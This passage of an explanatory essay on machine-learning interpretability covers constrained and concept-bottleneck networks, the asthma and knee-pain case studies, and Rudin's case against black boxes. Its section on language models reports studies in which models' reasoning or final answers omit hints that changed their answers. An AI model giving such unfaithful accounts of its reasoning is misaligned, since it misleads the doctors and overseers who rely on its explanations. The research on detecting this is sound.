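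He recommends that, before training a constrained model, designers compare the full model with one that lacks the inputs they want to constrain. If the difference is no larger than the noise, they will learn nothing about the trend from how much the constraint reduces performance.

Researchers can also look for the trend in the data without using a network. Statistical tests for this exist, but *Analyzing Deviations from Monotonic Trends through Database Repair* (2025) notes that a real trend is hard to separate from random fluctuation when data are noisy or sparse. It proposes measuring how much of a database would have to change for the trend to hold.

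None of these methods shows whether the experts or the data are right. In the asthma example, the constraint that lowers accuracy is medically correct. The comparison is still useful because it reveals a disagreement between the experts and the data that can't be seen in the constrained network alone. A hospital could use the constrained network for its patients and keep an unconstrained one for research.

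### Fixed vocabularies

A concept bottleneck's explanations can contain only the concepts on its list, so they can't include one that nobody has thought of. They could still reveal a new relation between known concepts, for example that bone spurs hurt only when the joint space is narrow.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes designs that add a side channel of unlabelled information:

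ŷ = f(ĉ, s)

Here ĉ is the list of concept scores and s is the side channel, such as a list of numbers the network computes from the image. One might reply to the argument above that a side channel makes discovery possible again. If adding the side channel improves predictions for new patients, the image probably contains something useful that the concept scores miss.

That is an incomplete discovery, because nobody knows yet what the useful thing is. The explanation also becomes less complete. Suppose a network predicts a pain score of 65 for a patient and explains it as 20 points for bone spurs, 15 for a narrow joint and 30 for the side channel. A radiologist can check the first 35 points, but the other 30 are as opaque as the constant-feature network.

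Even the 20 points for spurs may be misleading, because the side channel can carry part of their effect. Designers can reduce this problem by fitting the concept part first, freezing its weights, and training the side channel only on the remaining error.

A network with a side channel can reveal that researchers' list of concepts is incomplete, but people have to name what is missing. They could compare images with high and low values of s, propose a new concept, label images with it and add it to the list. If the side channel then improves accuracy much less than before, the new concept has captured most of what was missing.

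### Accuracy and relevance

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, set two standards for interpretations of a trained model. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

Elton argues that these standards are in tension for deep networks:

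1. Deep networks work by interpolating between a very large number of training examples, using many features that are peculiar to those examples.
2. A more accurate account of the computation has to include more of this detail.
3. The detail means little to the people who use the network.
4. As the account becomes more accurate, it therefore becomes less relevant.

He illustrates the first premise with a flexible model fitted to noisy points along the curve y = x². The model follows the nearby points in each region and does not learn the formula. The explanation "the output is the square of the input" is useful and roughly correct where there are training points, but it fails beyond them. An exact explanation would describe how the output depends on the neighbouring points in each region, but few users could use it.

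Murdoch and colleagues instead see the common conflict as one between descriptive accuracy and predictive accuracy. Simple models are easy to describe correctly but may predict worse on complex data. Relevance helps decide which of the two matters more. Someone auditing a model for fairness, for instance, may care more about an accurate description.

Their definitions also suggest an answer to Elton, because an accurate statement doesn't have to be complete. "With normal oxygen, this patient's score would be 2.0 lower" is exactly true of the hospital model, and a doctor can use it. Murdoch and colleagues note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different but consistent interpretations of the same model.

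Elton's argument is more persuasive when someone needs to know how the network will treat unfamiliar cases. Any number of true statements about ordinary patients could fail to answer that, and he thinks only an account of the mechanism can help. A scientist may instead prefer a simplified account, because it can work better on unfamiliar cases than the network itself, as the dark matter formula did.

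### Error or discovery?

When an unconstrained network shows a surprising trend, the surprise doesn't reveal whether the network or the experts are wrong. Four steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive, can help to find out:

1. **Retrain the network and compare equally accurate models.** Researchers should vary the random starting weights, the sample of data and the type of model. If the trend is missing from some of the models, the data do not settle its direction.
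2. **Look for treatment and selection effects.** People may have acted on the input in a way that changed the outcome, or the input may have affected who entered the data.
3. **Test at another site.** The site should differ in whatever might have produced the trend by accident.
4. **Run an experiment.** This is the strongest test, but it is not always possible or ethical.

The first step follows a rule from Murdoch and colleagues, who advise against interpreting any part of a model that varies under small, reasonable changes to the model or the data. Because of the Rashomon effect, high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a part will be stable. A trend that persists after retraining is probably in the data, but it can still be misleading.

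A selection effect can reverse a trend even if everyone receives the same care. Suppose a hospital admits every pneumonia patient with asthma, but admits other patients only if their pneumonia is severe. Half of the asthma patients have mild pneumonia, with a death rate of 2%, and half have severe pneumonia, with a death rate of 16%, so 9% of them die overall. If 14% of the other admitted patients die, asthma looks protective, even though it raises the death rate in severe cases from 14% to 16%.

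### The procedure applied to asthma

The hospital model's asthma term, −0.7, would probably remain after the first step. In the real pneumonia data, a rule-based system, logistic regression and an additive model all associated asthma with a lower risk. The size of the term could still vary between models, because related inputs such as wheezing can account for part of the effect.

The second step changes the picture. We can use the invented death rates for patients under different kinds of care to calculate how much asthma changes the score z:

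| Patients compared | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma | Effect of asthma on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 7.0% | 11.2% | −0.52 |
| Ordinary care only | 25% | 12% | +0.89 |
| Intensive care only | 5% | 4% | +0.23 |

Asthma lowers the score only when the comparison mixes the two kinds of care. This strongly suggests a treatment effect, although the comparison within each kind of care could be biased because doctors chose which care each patient received.

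For the third step, the researchers need a hospital that does not give asthma patients priority. The treatment explanation implies that the term should shrink or become positive there. If it stayed at −0.7, they would have to look for another explanation.

For the fourth step, doctors can't withhold intensive care from patients who need it, but they could randomly offer faster care to some patients without asthma who would normally wait. If a smaller share of them died than among those who waited, this would support the idea that faster care protects patients, but it would not measure the effect of asthma itself.

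The asthma term is probably an error in a model for deciding who can wait. But the pattern may also have revealed something about treatment, because it suggested that faster care saves lives.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

A 2021 study of knee pain is a harder case. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for osteoarthritis. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade misses. Doctors developed the standard grading scale, the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, decades ago in white British populations.

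A team from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade radiologists assigned. The data came from the same 4,172 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative whose X-rays Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck. They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

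On a 100-point scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. The gap was still 9.7 points after the researchers controlled for the standard grade, but only 6.1 points after they controlled for the network's prediction instead. They made the same comparison for income and education:

| Gap in reported pain | Share the standard grade accounted for | Share the network accounted for |
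|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network explained an estimated 43% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%), leaving more than half unexplained. It accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between individual knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

Networks trained on diverse groups of patients reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average, while a network trained on an equally large group without Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much.

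Slides about the study on the National Academies website contain the inference that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee. Later work gives reason for caution. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to make absurd predictions from X-rays. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that one network could predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. Dartmouth Health explains that such networks can rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinic. When the researchers tried to remove these cues, the networks learned other hidden patterns.

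Race is another possible cue. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity from medical scans. A network could therefore predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage in their knees.

The knee-pain team had tested for several of these problems. A one-point difference in the network's prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. The figure fell to 0.83 when the team controlled for race, income and education, and to 0.77 in a separate check that controlled for the clinic, the time of the X-ray, body mass index and other personal details. These variables therefore explain only part of the network's success, though the team could not control for unrecorded cues.

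The researchers also tested the network on each of the five clinics in turn, after training it on the other four. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review, does not regard such tests as truly independent, because all the clinics followed the same protocols and recruited similar participants. The knee-pain team also called for tests in other populations.

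### Which demands the knee-pain network met

The network did not give doctors reasons in medical terms. A heat map showed that it responded to the knee joint, but the researchers could not determine which features it used there. *Mask of Truth*, which examines networks that analyze eye photographs and chest X-rays, warns that a model may focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature.

The network partly met the scientist's demand. The researchers controlled for the standard grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, and the relation between the network's prediction and pain hardly changed. So the X-rays seem to contain information about pain that these measures miss. A concept bottleneck limited to those features, without leakage, could not have used it. But nobody could say what the information was, and no experiment had tested whether it reflected a cause of pain.

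The network's predictions were strongly related to the standard grade, so it would probably have passed a trend check that required predicted pain to rise with the grade on average. It would have failed a stricter check that never allowed a knee with a higher grade to receive a lower pain prediction. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, only 49% of the knees fell into the group that matched their grade.

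Enforcing the strict rule would have removed most of what made the network useful. The five groups still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain, almost as much as the original predictions. Most of the network's advantage therefore came from ranking knees differently from radiologists, not from making finer distinctions within each grade.

The strict rule is also not a proper monotonicity test. The network's only input was the image, and the grade describes that image, so an auditor can't change the grade alone. Designers could instead give a network both the image and the grade, and require that predicted pain never fall when only the grade rises. This constraint would still allow the discovery, because a knee with a low grade could receive a high pain prediction due to something else in the image.

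The answer matters because severity can influence who receives a new knee. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the grade with the network's prediction but kept the number of knees rated severe the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. To find out whether these patients would benefit, researchers could randomly assign surgery or other treatment to people with severe pain, a low grade and a high prediction from the network. Greater relief after surgery would support using the prediction to choose patients, even if nobody could yet name the damage the network detects.

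## Language models that explain themselves

Unlike the knee-pain network, a language model can give doctors reasons in medical terms for any answer. It is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, so it can write both an answer and a fluent justification in the vocabulary of almost any field. But the justification may not match the computation that produced the answer.

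### Why written reasons are not built-in explanations

Suppose a language model receives the record of the 80-year-old with low oxygen and asthma. It answers "high risk", then adds that the patient is old and has low oxygen. The answer and the reasons are separate outputs of one network, as in Elton's proposal, so rewriting the reasons would not change the answer.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes this in two steps:

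c = M(x)

ŷ = M(x, c)

Here M is the model, x is the question, c is the written reasoning and ŷ is the answer. The answer can depend on the reasoning because the model receives c as input. But the model also receives x again, so it can take any part of its answer straight from the question. The second stage of a concept bottleneck, by contrast, receives only the concept scores.

A language model's written reasoning can contribute to its answers to some questions but not others. In a long calculation, the model may need the intermediate results it has written down, but it may be able to answer an easy question without writing any. Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, the text may leave out whatever led the model to write that reasoning.

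### Do the reasons mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer. For example, they could add a note to the patient's record saying that a senior doctor considers the risk low. If the model's answer then changes from "high" to "low", the note influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasons mention the note.

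In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that hinted at a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

Those models are now obsolete, and they had not been trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with that training. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

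*Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for some newer models, but only in the reasoning that comes before the answer. The text that users see as the answer rarely mentioned the hint:

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses how 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Cases defined this way may include some in which the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

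A doctor who sees only the final answer would therefore miss much of what the reasoning reveals. But the exact rates depend on which grader judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. They disagreed most about hints that gave a user's opinion, where their ratings differed by 43 percentage points. Because graders can differ this much, the 2025 and 2026 results don't show how much models have improved.

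*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to judging faithfulness by whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint it was given. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so leaving something out makes it incomplete but not necessarily false. A mention can also mislead, because a model may compare its finished answer with a hint that played no part in producing it.

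The first point is fair if faithfulness means only that what the text states is true, but it is less reassuring for a doctor who wants a second opinion. If the senior doctor's note changed the model's answer and the explanation mentions only oxygen levels, the doctor who asked will mistake a repeated opinion for an independent one.

### Do the reasons help people predict other answers?

Another test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) prefer this approach in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because planted hints influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to study.

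They used descriptions of real cases, such as patients with possible heart disease and employees who might leave their jobs. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer for the similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
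4. The first model answers the question about the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 percentage points available, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the explanations make predictions worse.

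Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictor models. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was highest for questions about diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved. It spared the women both times, which the principle does not explain. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's answer in the similar case.

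Mayne and colleagues conclude that these failures occurred mostly because the models had difficulty describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. In the questions about income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not, which suggests that the models were not simply hiding social bias.

One experiment tested whether a model's explanations contain anything that another model could not infer. It replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, including a fall from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but those from other models delivered around 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model could guess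 from the case and the answer.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with people as well as language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that adding a model's explanation did not improve predictions when the predictors already had the transcript of the model's behaviour. It tested explanations from a small and a large Qwen model, using five predictors that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

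The researchers also trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. The paper suggests that the kind of task may explain the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results. When a patient is described by ten features, there are few possible reasons for an answer, whereas almost anything in a long transcript could have mattered.

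Even a high gain does not show that any particular explanation is reliable. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average, which may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need worst-case guarantees.

### Training models to describe their own workings

If ordinary training does not produce reliable self-descriptions, researchers can train for them directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first ran standard experiments on a model's internals, then trained models to write down the results. They used three kinds of question:

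- **What does an internal feature respond to?** If a feature is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the model being trained received each feature's numbers in place of a word.
- **What happens if part of the internal activity changes?** The researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model had to predict whether the output would change, and to what.
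- **What happens without a hint?** The question was a multiple-choice problem that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The trained model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models have "privileged access" to themselves, meaning that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. The term does not imply that the model is conscious of anything. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two models of similar size, explain themselves and each other. The hint task used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

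| Task and measure | Model being explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features, correlation × 100 | Llama | 45.1 | 40.6 |
| Changed internal activity, exact answers | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Changed internal activity, exact answers | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint, exact answers | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint, exact answers | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |

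The correlation in the first row is between a feature's true activity and the activity that another model predicts from the description. The first four rows support the hypothesis, but the last contradicts it, because Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that each model was still better at explaining itself than at explaining the other. They conclude that privileged access helps but that a more capable model can overcome this advantage.

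Part of the advantage may come from a shared internal format. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about nine times the size of the smaller model, scored only 39.5 on the first task when it had to learn from scratch to convert the smaller model's internal format into its own. After it was trained separately on this conversion, it scored 45.2, about the same as the smaller model.

The models can also guess some of the answers. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activity from Qwen in the second task, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could apparently predict most outcomes from the sentence and the location of the change.

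Before training, Qwen predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 0.4% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Training raised Qwen's share of exact answers from 30.2% to 62.7%, while Llama's fell slightly, from 21.0% to 18.2%.

The resulting descriptions are still post-hoc explanations. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to describe the original, which they left unchanged, so the original's answers do not depend on the descriptions. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li proposes a stronger, causal link between a model's self-description and its behavior. Training a diagnostic model to defer less often to users' suggestions should change its self-description to match, and training it to say that it ignores such suggestions should make it ignore them.

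Such a link would be hard to maintain. Li notes that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour and make the descriptions it was trained on out of date. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiments and train the model again.

### A language model with named concepts

Designers can make part of a language model's computation readable instead of asking the model to describe it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* gives the example of Backpack models, which store several meanings for each word as separate lists of numbers and use a weighted sum of these lists to predict the next word. The weights depend on the context and are never negative.

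The company Guide Labs applied a similar idea to named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Just before the last layer, Steerling divides its internal activity h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the network multiplies by the concept's current strength. The last layer is linear, so the score for each possible word is also a sum of three contributions. The named concepts come from a library of 33,732, which other language models helped compile by tagging millions of documents. Steerling has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learned without labels.

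Suppose the score for the word "pneumonia" is 6.0. A concept called "respiratory disease" contributes 4.0, unnamed concepts contribute 1.5 and the remainder contributes 0.5. A user can see how much the named concept added and remove that concept to see how the output changes.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation by two conditions. **Agreement** means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input. If Δ is the actual change in a word's score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, then:

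|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the largest error allowed. In the example, removing "respiratory disease" alone lowers the score by exactly 4.0, as the explanation implies, so the error is zero.

**Validity** means that training has prepared the model for the kind of change being made. SHAP violates this condition when it creates impossible patients. Steerling learned by restoring words that had been replaced with a special mask, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model a familiar kind of input.

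Neither condition guarantees that the concepts mean anything. Steerling computes the remainder by subtracting the concepts from h, so the three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts are random. Madsen and colleagues also warn of concept leakage, where, for example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation could then perfectly predict the effect of removing "sports", even though the name doesn't fully describe the concept.

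Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore adds three conditions. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation, their names must describe them accurately, and together they must account for a large enough share of the output.

Steerling's concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to word scores, measured by size and ignoring plus and minus signs. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that users can read is smaller. Ignoring signs can also make the remainder look unimportant. For example, if named concepts add 10 to a word's score, unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts account for 95% by this measure, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

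The evidence about names is mixed. In one study, people saw lists of words that were unusually common in texts tagged with a concept. In 55% of ratings they saw a recognisable idea, in 27% a borderline one, and in the rest mostly noise. In a second study of 34 concepts, people rated the library's names about as highly as names written by other people. Both studies tested the library rather than what the concepts do inside Steerling. To test the concepts inside Steerling, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

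An early version of Steerling also failed the validity condition for changes to its concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer its writing by strengthening chosen concepts. This brought out the intended topic slightly better than asking for it in the prompt, but the quality of the text fell from 1.59 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers attribute both problems to the absence of such changes in the model's training, and added them in a later training stage.

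### What readable concepts cost

Steerling's main training run used 1.2 trillion words and pieces of words and took about 21 days on 320 processors. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These models differ from Steerling in more than their concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

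Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by about the same small amount at every scale. This trend may look too favourable because the concept library is the same size for every model. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the smallest interpretable models at a disadvantage and exaggerates how quickly interpretable models improve with scale.

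The company also tried dropping the remainder, so that every score came entirely from concepts, but decided that the loss of capability was too large.

### Transformers with few connections

Steerling's concepts explain only the last step. The earlier layers, which determine how strong each concept is, are an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

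To make the earlier steps readable too, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each unit then connects to only a few others, so people can trace its inputs and outputs. For a given task, the researchers removed as many units as they could without making the model fail. The remaining units formed a circuit, the small part of the network that does the task.

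In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones.
2. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a written explanation can provide, because it shows that these connections are both sufficient and necessary for the task.

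Across a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

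### Language models and the three demands

Doctors can get reasons in medical terms from a language model more easily than from any other kind of network. The text doesn't show whether those reasons are faithful, but doctors can test them. If the model gives low oxygen as its reason for rating a patient high-risk, the doctor can change the record to normal oxygen and ask again in a new conversation. If the rating stays the same, low oxygen was not decisive on its own.

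Steerling's explanations are more closely tied to its computation but may be less useful to a doctor. Its concepts are mostly topics, and they explain why the model wrote particular words. A doctor who learns that the concept "respiratory disease" made the word "pneumonia" more likely still doesn't know why the patient is in danger. A sparse circuit describes the computation in more detail, but it consists of units and connections that someone first has to translate into medical terms.

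An auditor can largely ignore what the model writes about itself and run trend checks on its answers. Swapping the genders in the traffic dilemma showed that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, and nobody had to judge its explanation. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should ask each version of a question several times and compare how often the model gives each answer. None of these designs guarantees that a patient's predicted risk will rise when their oxygen falls.

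Scientists have gained the least so far. The models that Li and colleagues trained describe what a network's features respond to, which is a fact about the network, not about disease or physics. Steerling might represent an unknown relation among its unnamed concepts, but people would still have to work out what those concepts stand for and test the relation outside the model. The quotation-mark circuit shows that researchers can recover a complete rule from a trained transformer, but programmers already knew that rule.

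## Whether high-stakes decisions need self-explanatory models

Most high-stakes decisions don't require a system that can write. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner is likely to be arrested again, and a hospital wants to know a patient's risk of death. Developers can often make these predictions with either a black box and a post-hoc explanation or a model that people can read directly. Rudin argues that they should build the readable model whenever it is equally accurate.

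### Rudin's recommendation

Rudin calls readable models "interpretable", and includes short formulas and lists of rules as well as self-explanatory networks. Her argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the black box without its users noticing.
2. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which matches what the model computes.
3. For most high-stakes problems, developers can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box.
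4. Where they can, the black box adds a risk without a benefit, so nobody should use it.

The argument does not rule out a black box for problems where no interpretable model matches it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, recommending against black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary and expressing doubt that they ever are.

Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain decisions, no organisation could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. She also offers a weaker version, in which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and so would at least have to try them. She concedes that applying the strict rule too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would benefit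 society.

Companies have little reason to try building self-explanatory models on their own. They can charge for every prediction of a secret model, but hardly for a rule anyone can apply by hand. They also don't suffer the harm from a wrong prediction. In Rudin's example, a mistake in a complicated score keeps a prisoner in jail for years, while the company that designed the score is unaffected.

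### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. She compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
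- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false alarms, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute on this dataset.

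A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see immediately that the list predicts an arrest because of his age and sex alone. He may well object that this is unfair, especially since the list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences. A model he can read may still be unjust, but he can see which rule to contest.

A judge can also see what the list leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it themselves, and many may not know this.

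Short lists of inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But this is an argument for using few inputs rather than for transparency, since a readable formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

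The example is limited evidence about neural networks because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The three rules therefore match a secret model, not a complicated one. For complicated models, she relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime. One likely reason is that the available data contain little else that helps predict reoffending. The best monotonic network that Sartor and colleagues compared on COMPAS data was only 69.5% accurate.

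### Accuracy on tables, images and text

The accuracy premise is most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. In Rudin's work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they arose. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

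Other evidence suggests that self-explanatory models usually, but not always, perform about as well as other models. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, additive models matched boosted trees on average but did worse than a random forest on one set of intensive care records. In Koklev's credit data, monotonic constraints reduced performance by between almost nothing and 2.9%. The Parkinson's network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

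That last problem would make Rudin's strict rule hard to enforce. Suppose a hospital tests an interpretable model and a black box on 500 patients. The models disagree on 50 patients, and each is right on 25 of those. Their accuracy is tied in this test, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points. Among 10,000 future patients, the interpretable model could make anywhere from about 280 fewer to 280 more mistakes than the black box. A regulator would have to decide how large a test must be before a tie counts as equal accuracy.

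Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes in accuracy. Many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, which is known as the Rashomon effect. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. She presents this as a reason to look for such a model, not as proof that one exists. The argument is less persuasive for images, where the set of accurate models could be enormous without including any that computes its answer from features people can name.

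Rudin's example for images is the prototype network, which compares parts of a picture with stored examples. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. However, *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) states that learning prototypes during training is complicated and may reduce performance.

Researchers also dispute whether prototype networks are interpretable. *Birds look like cars* (2025) calls them "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and regards the prototypes as a tool for questioning a network after training. *MonoQPM* (2026) observes that designs with built-in interpretability often need further post-hoc analysis before people can understand them thoroughly. A hospital that buys such a network may therefore still depend on post-hoc explanations, which Rudin wants to avoid.

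Concept bottlenecks were as accurate as an ordinary network on knee X-rays, but less accurate on photographs of birds. They were also less accurate on Skirzyński and colleagues' fictional robots, even with the right concepts.

For general-purpose language models, the premise is currently false. Only Steerling's last step is readable, and sparse transformers need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability.

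However, many decisions based on text need only part of what a language model can do. A hospital could use a language model to extract facts such as "low oxygen" from a patient's notes, then calculate the risk with a readable formula. The extraction would still be opaque, but a doctor could check each fact against the notes.

### Reliability without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested reliability can matter more than an explanation. Medicine partly works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience showed that it worked.

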